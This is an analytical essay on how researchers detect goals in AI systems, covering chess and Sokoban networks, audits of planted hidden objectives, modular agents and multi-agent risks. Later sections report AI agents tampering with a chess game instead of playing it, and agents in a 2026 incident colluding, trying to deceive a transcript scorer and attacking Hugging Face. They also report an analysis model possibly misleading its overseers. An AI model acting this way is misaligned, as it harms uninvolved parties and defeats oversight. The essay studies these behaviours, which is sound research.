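Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes a picture that much discussion of AI risk assumes. In this picture, an AI system has a "goal slot", which holds what it is trying to achieve, and a "goal-pursuing engine", which contains its knowledge of the world and its ability to plan. If the contents of the slot change, the same engine pursues the new goal. The hand-written tutor with a stored target score fits this picture exactly, because a developer can change that one number without changing anything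 else.

Carlsmith calls this *clean* goal-directedness. In the *messy* kind, behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, and it is hard to separate goals from subgoals, beliefs and skills. He suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. A person can reason out how to do an unfamiliar task, which suggests a general planner. But people may also grab a cookie as they pass the jar without deciding to, and a bond trader may rely on rules of thumb that would fail in another market. Carlsmith thinks AI systems of roughly human ability will plausibly be somewhat messy too, since rules of thumb are fast and work well in familiar conditions.

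He gives the example of two equally clever and fit people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's horror at the work gets in his way however hard he tries. Nobody could turn Bob into Fred by changing one entry in a list of goals. If a network is like Bob, no small set of weights corresponds to its goal, and giving it a different goal would also mean changing its habits and patterns of attention.

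*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that there is little reason to expect training to produce a goal slot. Developers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts. An engine ready for any goal has to keep information that its present task doesn't need, and it can't use shortcuts that work only for that task. In the essay's preferred account, a network learns many habits, each triggered by its context, and people may then sum up the resulting behaviour by attributing a goal to the network.

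The comparison with assembled systems is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that networks do better when people don't fix the boundaries between parts in advance, but not whether networks develop boundaries of their own. A language model that takes instructions from millions of users also needs a lot of flexible machinery, whatever its drawbacks. Carlsmith treats the question as undecided, and probably only examining actual networks will settle it.

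### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) described a more specific thing to look for, an optimiser. According to the paper's definition, as quoted in *Counting arguments*, an optimiser searches internally through a set of possibilities for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A *learned optimiser* is a network that acquired its search through training, whereas people wrote Stockfish's search.

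Finding a search inside a network would not show what the network as a whole is for, just as the engine's search for a win does not show what the tutor is for. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* illustrates this with a hospital planning system. A language model writes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The search has a clear objective, but the plan the hospital gets also depends on what the language model tends to write.

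Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in 1,000 has the staff clean the operating room all day and never operate, and that the classifier always rates such plans safest. If the system chooses from a batch of 10 plans, the chance that the batch contains one of these is about 1%, so the system nearly always picks an ordinary plan that looks fairly safe. With the same objective but a batch of 5,000, the chance is over 99%, so the system nearly always picks a plan with no operations.

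According to the essay, even unlimited search for a simple inner objective need not make the whole system pursue that objective in flexible or dangerous ways. That is plausible for this design, because the classifier has information only about what past plans looked like. It would be less plausible if the search used an accurate model of consequences, because the search could then find unusual plans that really did prevent lawsuits.

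### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and tested whether the network looks ahead by itself. Without the search program, the network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

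The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves and a smaller, weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move. Leela's network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check whether the activity for h4 already affected the network's choice of the knight move.

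To do this they used *activation patching*. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that had a large effect on the network's preferred move. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its activity on a single square with the activity from the altered position. When they did this in layer 10 to the square where the third move lands, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. They compared this with the other squares, leaving out the first move's landing square and the altered square. Patching the most influential of the remaining 61 lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50% to about 37%.

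They also found a component that often passes information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. The strength of that link is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the component's other 4,095 links to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a network's internal activity. It identified where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%, so the first probe was not computing the move itself.

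This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a learned optimiser would have to. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network does consider alternative lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly from one position to another.

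### Wins that the network finds but does not play

Finding look-ahead in the same network is not enough to predict its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network ranked the winning move first at some intermediate layer but no longer did by the last one. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

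The network still looked ahead in these positions. Patching gave the same pattern as before, and probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. The error arose in the late layers, which gave more weight to the safety of the network's own king and to the opponent's threats. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Editing the activity in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats let the network solve 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

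Leela's network somewhat resembles the chess tutor here, because one part finds the winning move and a later stage plays a different one. However, a second output of the same network, which predicts the result of the game, rated the winning move above the chosen one in 97% of these positions. With enough outside search, the full engine also found the wins. The network's choice of move therefore doesn't show that it aims at safety instead of winning. Sandmann and colleagues think caution is a sensible habit in ordinary games that carries over to rare positions where it doesn't help. Their account is still rough, because they measured safety with scoring rules from an old version of Stockfish and made their edits to only one network.

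### Editing a plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. One bad push can make the level impossible. The network learned to play through reinforcement learning and has no built-in model of the game to plan with.

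Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so they were reading something the network had computed. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network dropped some that turned out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start.

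To find out whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They edited the network's activity by adding the pattern that a probe had learned for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of the same size with patterns from untrained probes.

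| Layer edited | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for untrained probes varied widely, but the trained probes did better in every case. The researchers' edits to the route show that the plans cause the moves. They also show that the plans are only a means to an end, because the boxes still ended up on the targets.

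It is less clear where the goal itself would be. Editing the network's record of which squares are targets might change only its representation of the level, leaving it to push boxes onto whichever squares it now represented as targets. A network trained on one game may not represent the goal separately at all, because the goal never changes and training can build it into the planning process.

### A language model on a grid

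A language model that follows instructions needs such a record because its task changes with every prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports the results of probing GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it moved across grids 7 to 15 squares wide. The model received the whole grid as text and had to choose one step at a time towards a goal square.

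The researchers recorded the model's activity just before it began reasoning about a move and just after it finished. From the earlier activity, a probe could label the squares as wall, open space, goal or the model's own position with roughly 70 to 75% accuracy. The resulting map was imprecise, but even on the largest grids the probe's best guesses for the goal and the model's position were off by less than two squares on average. After the reasoning, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

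Information about the next step moved in the opposite direction. A second kind of probe predicted the next ten actions at once, so it could not use earlier actions to predict later ones.

| What the probe had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| Next five actions | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

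Reasoning therefore seems to replace a rough picture of the grid and the route with a clearer choice of the next step. Random guessing is easy to beat on the five-action figure, because a route across a grid often continues in the same direction for several steps.

The maps may also explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map decoded by the probe. A model that heads efficiently for where its map places the goal is still pursuing the goal. But some of these matches would occur by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did.

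Changing the model's behaviour worked less well than in Sokoban. The researchers moved the goal or the model's position, recorded the activity, and copied it into a run on the original grid. In 456 attempts on single layers, the chosen action never changed. It did change when they copied the activity in every layer at once, either at the part of the text that describes the grid or just before the answer. But copying everything the model has computed about the grid is almost the same as giving it a different grid, so this is weak evidence of where a goal might be. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use at that point, or that it also keeps somewhere else.

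### The useless key

The researchers also gave the model grids with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

If this is a stray subgoal, it seems weaker than that of the maze agent that collected keys it had no chests for. About 97% of the language model's moves were optimal, so only about one in fifty wrongly headed for the key, and some of those would have done so by accident. The maze agent went out of its way for every key, whereas the language model ignored the key in 83% of runs.

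In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in a matching grid without a key. These results fit a mild attraction to the key that matters most when the routes are otherwise equal.

The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association when it is irrelevant to the task. The prompt may also have contributed, since it described how keys work and emphasized that the model must pick one up before it can open a door.

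Distraction seems the better explanation for now, but further tests could distinguish it from a subgoal. If the key is a subgoal, the model should take a detour when a wall blocks the direct way to it, and the key should stop affecting the model's path once the model has it. If the word "key" is merely distracting, the model should be less likely to move toward the same object when the prompt calls it a pebble. Researchers could also look inside the model for a plan that leads to the key and then to the goal, since distraction could cause a stray step or two without one.

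### Objectives that somebody planted

When an agent collects a key it has no use for, nobody knows for certain what its goal is. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a chosen objective and then testing whether a method for detecting goals finds it.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test on two models, each with three planted objectives. One was to promote a dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers collected answers to prompts that brought out the objective and to similar prompts that didn't. They subtracted the part of the model's activity that their method could already account for from ordinary text, and split the remainder into separate features. They then ranked the features by how much more active they were when the model showed the objective. For the dessert objective, the top features responded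 to phrases such as "signature mousse cakes".

When the researchers suppressed what they had found, the model stopped showing the planted behaviour on the audit prompts, all of which had triggered it before. Its answers to the control prompts stayed free of the behaviour. The edit had to continue while the model wrote its answer, and applying it only while the model read the prompt had no effect.

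This is a clean result, but finding an unknown objective would be much harder. The researchers knew that an objective was present and which prompts would reveal it. They had added each objective to a finished model as a small, separate set of weights, so it stood out from what the model had learned before. A goal that had developed gradually throughout training might influence every answer a little. If so, researchers would have no control prompts without it, and they couldn't be certain when their search was complete.

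A model trained to have a particular objective may not end up with it. *AuditBench* (2026) is a benchmark for auditing methods that uses models meant to have hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether the benchmark's 13 models behaved as described before trying its own method on them. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The method worked on all seven, but an auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right.

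The planted behaviours are also narrower than the goals people worry about. One AuditBench model is supposed to be sceptical of regulation when it discusses particular AI laws. A model could have that tendency on one subject without pursuing any goal across conversations.

### What a goal of the whole would look like

A more convincing internal sign would be one representation that steers many modules across different tasks, and that changes what they all do when somebody edits it. Suppose the chess tutor is now a large system that plans lessons, chooses moves and talks to the child, and that researchers have found a pattern of activity that seems to stand for the child coming back. They replace it with a pattern for the child winning next month's tournament. If the pattern really holds the system's goal, the results might look like this:

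| Part | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson planner | Picks activities the child enjoys | Picks the endings the child plays worst |
| Move chooser | Keeps games level | Plays the openings that the child's rivals use |
| Chat program | Invites the child back | Sets homework |
| Engine | Scores moves accurately | Gives the same scores |

The engine's row matters as much as the others because an edit that changed the scores would have damaged a skill or a belief, and that damage alone might explain the tutor's new moves.

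A pattern that changes many modules at once is not necessarily a goal, because one that made the tutor answer in French might do so too. The changes also have to serve the same outcome and adapt when the means to it change. If the tournament switched to five-minute games, the lesson planner should start to include practice in fast play and the chat program should suggest a clock, without any further edit. As Rajcic and Søgaard would point out, several descriptions of the outcome might still fit, but the researchers could test the ones they cared about.

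None of the edits in these studies comes close to meeting this standard. The Sokoban edits changed a route but not its destination, the Leela edits changed how cautiously one network played, and the edits in the dessert test removed a sales pitch.

A failed search would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because the sign depends on the system having something like Carlsmith's goal slot. A messy system, or a pair of modules like the actor and critic, could pursue an outcome quite reliably without such a slot.

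## Systems assembled from many modules or agents

Researchers can build a system from modules whose goals they already know and watch what it does, instead of searching a finished system for a goal.

### Chess without a player

Kofman, Campitelli and Levin (2025), in *Chess as a Model of Collective Intelligence*, built a chess side with no player directing the pieces. Each piece selected its preferred move, and a fixed rule decided which piece moved. A piece could see only the squares within a set distance, had no memory of earlier positions and could not plan several moves ahead. Its main drive was to capture enemy pieces, which the researchers compared to an animal's need for food.

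In the first version, each turn followed three rules:

1. If any piece could make a capture, one did. Priority went to pieces that had gone a long time without capturing or moving.
2. If no capture was possible, an undefended piece in danger had first claim on the move.
3. Moves that would put a piece in danger came last.

The side that followed these rules won about 20% of its games against Stockfish, which the researchers weakened to a rating of about 300 by making it always play its third-best move. A side whose pieces moved at random won none of its 50 games against it.

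The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust 13 numbers, such as how far a piece could see and how much weight it gave to danger, captures and getting closer to the enemy king. The algorithm selected for versions that won most often. The best result was a 44% win rate against a slightly stronger Stockfish, rated about 500. Kofman and colleagues put the side's average rating at 750 and its peak at 1050, roughly the level of a human novice.

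They describe checkmate as the collective's purpose and as an emergent outcome that the algorithm does not specifically encode. Campitelli, a former chess coach, played several games against the collective and compared it to a clever six-year-old who has just learned the rules. It was excellent at spotting captures but seemed to have no concept of check, let alone checkmate. After taking most of the opponent's pieces, it would either draw by stalemate, leaving the king with no legal move, or give checkmate by chance.

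A side trying to win and a side trying to capture pieces would make much the same moves while there are plenty of pieces to capture. At the end of the game, though, a side trying to win would take care to avoid stalemate. This side does not, so trying to capture pieces explains its play better, and its wins look like a by-product.

Another version supports this reading. When the researchers gave the pieces a drive to threaten enemy pieces as well as capture them, the win rate of those with the longest sight rose from 20% to 42%. Campitelli found that this version constantly gave check, which made it more likely to hit on checkmate. It would also take a pawn with its queen and then lose the queen. The side won about twice as often, but there was no sign that it had begun to aim at winning.

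The evolved version has a better claim to the goal of winning, because win rate determined which numbers survived. The best teams gave almost no weight to how long a piece had gone without a capture, and their pieces tended not to return to protect their king. But the goal of winning belonged to the evolutionary algorithm. If the rules changed so that stalemate counted as a win, a new round of evolution would probably produce different numbers, but the finished team would play as before. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the team and the process that shaped it could together count as an agent that wants to win, but the finished team alone could not.

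### One module for each need

Dulberg and colleagues (2023), in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, gave each module a need that the whole system had to meet, whereas the chess pieces' drives served their side only loosely. Their simulated agents had to keep several internal variables steady, as an animal has to keep up its supplies of food and water. One design was a single learner that tried to maximise one measure of how well it was balancing all its needs. The other had a separate module for each need, and the modules competed for control of the agent's actions.

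Dulberg and colleagues found that the modular agents kept the variables much steadier. The single learner's task is difficult when there are many needs and the world keeps changing.

A simplified example suggests one reason. Suppose a trip to the river adds 2 points to an agent's water and subtracts 2 from its food. If a single learner measures only the sum, the trip leaves the total unchanged, and the learner has no reason to repeat or avoid it. Separate modules would learn that the river is good for water and bad for food, and the agent could use both facts when it needed water. Competition between modules can also help an agent explore. The water module may take the agent somewhere the food module never would have, and the food module then learns what is there too.

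Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the same principles may explain why people have long described humans as having "multiple selves". The performance advantage supports that idea better than Wentworth's result about committees, which showed only that subagents could produce certain preferences. Evolution could favour a design that performs better, although this doesn't show that human brains have such a design.

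Only the single learner had the overall goal, a balance between its needs, written into it as a number to maximise. Yet the modular agent, in which each module served one need, came closer to achieving that goal. An observer who judged the two by behaviour would probably find the modular agent more strongly directed at that balance, even though its code contained no measure of it. The modules' drives together covered everything the whole agent had to achieve. The chess side was also built from parts with narrow drives, but nothing in those drives distinguished checkmate from stalemate.

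### Winning by other means

A chess engine pursues its goal only through moves on the board, partly because it can do nothing except choose moves. A language model that can run commands on a computer has more options. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told such models to win against a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before they answer, often tampered with the game instead of trying to win by playing chess. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. An earlier version of the paper reported the same pattern with OpenAI's o1-preview in place of o3.

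As the forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* argued, a program's legal moves reveal little about what it would favour outside chess. Bondarenko and colleagues gave their models options besides legal moves, and for some of them "winning" included results that no chess player would accept as a win.

It is less clear what GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were aiming at. Their behaviour changed after they were told that normal play was hopeless, which fits a goal of winning, because a system that wanted to win would then look for another method. But they may instead have taken the remark as a hint that the user wanted them to do something other than play normally. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by adding that the user wanted to study a fair game. A model that was trying to please the user should then keep playing normally and lose.

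These results also matter for systems that contain an engine. Suppose a developer replaced the chess tutor's levelling rule with a language model that could edit the lesson records. If someone told the language model to make sure the records showed level games, it might change the records and leave the games lopsided. The engine would still only score moves, but that would not prevent the language model from changing the records.

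### Narrow tools acting together

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, suggest that a group of AI systems could have capabilities and goals that its members lack. A group might, for example, make up for its members' narrow skills or their lack of long-term planning and memory. Like Dennett, Hammond and colleagues attribute a goal to a system only when this helps predict its behavior. They argue that narrow tools may together act as a seemingly goal-directed collective even if it isn't useful to attribute a goal to any one of them.

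One example is a group of moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot is programmed only to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content, but together they might subtly and systematically shift users' political views.

The bots could cause this political shift without aiming at it. Suppose angry posts hold people's attention and happen to favour one party. The bots would promote those posts and users would drift towards that party, just as the chess side drifted towards checkmate by capturing pieces. Researchers could test whether the shift was a goal by looking at what happened when angry posts began to favour the other party. If the bots then pushed users the other way, engagement would explain their behaviour better than politics. If they found new ways to help the original party, it would make sense to say the group had a political goal.

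Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that discussions of this kind are quite speculative. Their evidence came from simpler systems, such as a swarm of termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central coordination. They knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. But they thought such agents might form a higher-level agent more easily than animals do, because AI agents can readily share information, copy themselves and update their behaviour.

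Later work continued to rely on hypothetical cases. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and the other about social welfare. In the first, trading agents might come to keep energy prices high without explicitly agreeing to. That would be harmful, but each agent might only be trying to maximise its own profit.

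### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI, where they analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

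Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. They soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

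The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues judged that the main motive was to understand how the scorer worked. In a summary published the next day, Greenblatt listed finding solutions to particular tasks as a less common reason. Both motives could explain the same break-in, so the actions alone did not show what the agents wanted.

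It is harder to say whether the group had a goal of its own. The strongest evidence that it did is that some agents took part in experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, to gather information for what they called the "collective". The agents also divided up the work and developed rules for sharing equipment. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

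But most of this would also make sense if each agent's only goal was to pass its own task. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all of them had tasks from the same benchmark. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all, so each agent had its own reason to cooperate.

The self-sacrifice is harder to explain this way, but its significance depends on what the agents thought they were giving up. Suppose an experiment would end one agent's run but raise 300 others' chances of passing by one percentage point each. The group would gain three expected passes. A volunteer that thought it otherwise had a 50% chance of passing would be giving up half an expected pass to help the others, while one that thought the scorer was certain to fail it anyway would be giving up nothing.

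Recruiting agents often looked for others with little computing budget left. One recruiter argued that an agent had no score to lose because it had already seen an answer obtained by cheating. A commenter on the report found it interesting that agents would sacrifice themselves for the cause, even if they needed this justification. Volunteering by agents with nothing to lose is weak evidence of a shared goal, though something must still have led them to help. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had a general inclination to help their "peers".

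Imitation or obedience may explain some of that inclination. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Participation had been about 20% until one agent confirmed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked, and agents that arrived later joined very quickly. The agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. But at least one agent refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious.

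The three explanations make different predictions about experiments that nobody has run:

| Change | Agents share a group goal | Each agent wants its own pass | Agents copy or obey others |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent receives a guaranteed pass | Keeps helping | Has no reason to help | Keeps helping while others do |
| Helping would cost an agent a good chance of passing | Helps if the others gain more | Refuses | Helps if others do or tell it to |
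| The group starts a project that cannot help anyone pass | Stays out | Stays out | Joins |

Researchers would need the model to run these experiments, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it and restricted research access, and the investigators could not query it. The existing transcripts might contain some natural versions of the tests, such as agents that solved their tasks properly and then kept helping. One of the investigators said in the comments that they had not examined the ends of the agents' runs, where such cases might appear. Training records might also help by showing whether OpenAI rewarded agents for a group's success or only for their own. METR has called for investigations into how motives like these arise from training and deployment.

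One episode resembles the tests for means and ends. The agent that had sent so many assignments sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in its task. When they found none, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack. This suggests that the attack was only a means, though the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. Activity in the whole group also fell on 12 July, after the attack had produced little information about the scorer, but a large fraction of the agents had stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside their control shut them down.

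Individual agents with the same goal and a trained habit of cooperating seem enough to explain what Wijk and colleagues report. A goal belonging to the group itself remains possible, and it would matter most if a group kept working after its members had got what they wanted. With or without such a goal, about 700 agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with the tasks OpenAI had set them.

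### Where the whole ends

These cases all assume that the observer knows what belongs to the system. Suppose the chess tutor now suggests moves to a parent, who plays them against the child. The only goal in the tutor's code is a level game, stored as a target score of zero. The parent wants the child to still be playing chess next year and will change the target if the child gets bored. The parent thus replaces the routine that checked each week whether the child had come back. For the tutor and parent together, a level game is a subgoal of keeping the child playing chess into next year.

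Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue for studying AI agents together with the people and surroundings they interact with. They build on Kenton and colleagues' definition and say that a system has *functional agency* if it meets three conditions:

- It generates actions that serve some objective.
- It can represent how actions lead to outcomes.
- It adapts when that relation changes, in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

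A parent who barely knows the rules of chess can move the pieces but relies on the tutor, which never moves them itself, to work out which move will keep the game level. Together they meet all three conditions, as long as one of them notices when something changes. Miehling and colleagues' definition requires the freedom to choose means but not the freedom to choose ends. In this example, the tutor finds the means to an end that the parent supplies.

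The person does not always supply the goal, however. An experimenter could find out who does by replacing the person and the adviser in turn. Suppose that in 100 positions, substituting a parent who wants the child to win changes the move in 70, while substituting an equally skilled tutor with a different target changes it in only 5. Then the parent mostly determines the goal. If the parent, old or new, always plays the tutor's first suggestion, replacing the parent will change nothing, while changing the tutor's target may change most of the moves. The pair would then be pursuing the tutor's target, even though the parent moves the pieces.

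An adviser can also influence the result by choosing what the person sees. In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for example, Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and chose which passages people inspected. The investigators found that the model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warned that it might have given them too charitable a picture of the agents' reasoning, and said they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The investigators set the questions and wrote the conclusions, but they could not be sure how far the model's leanings had shaped the answers.
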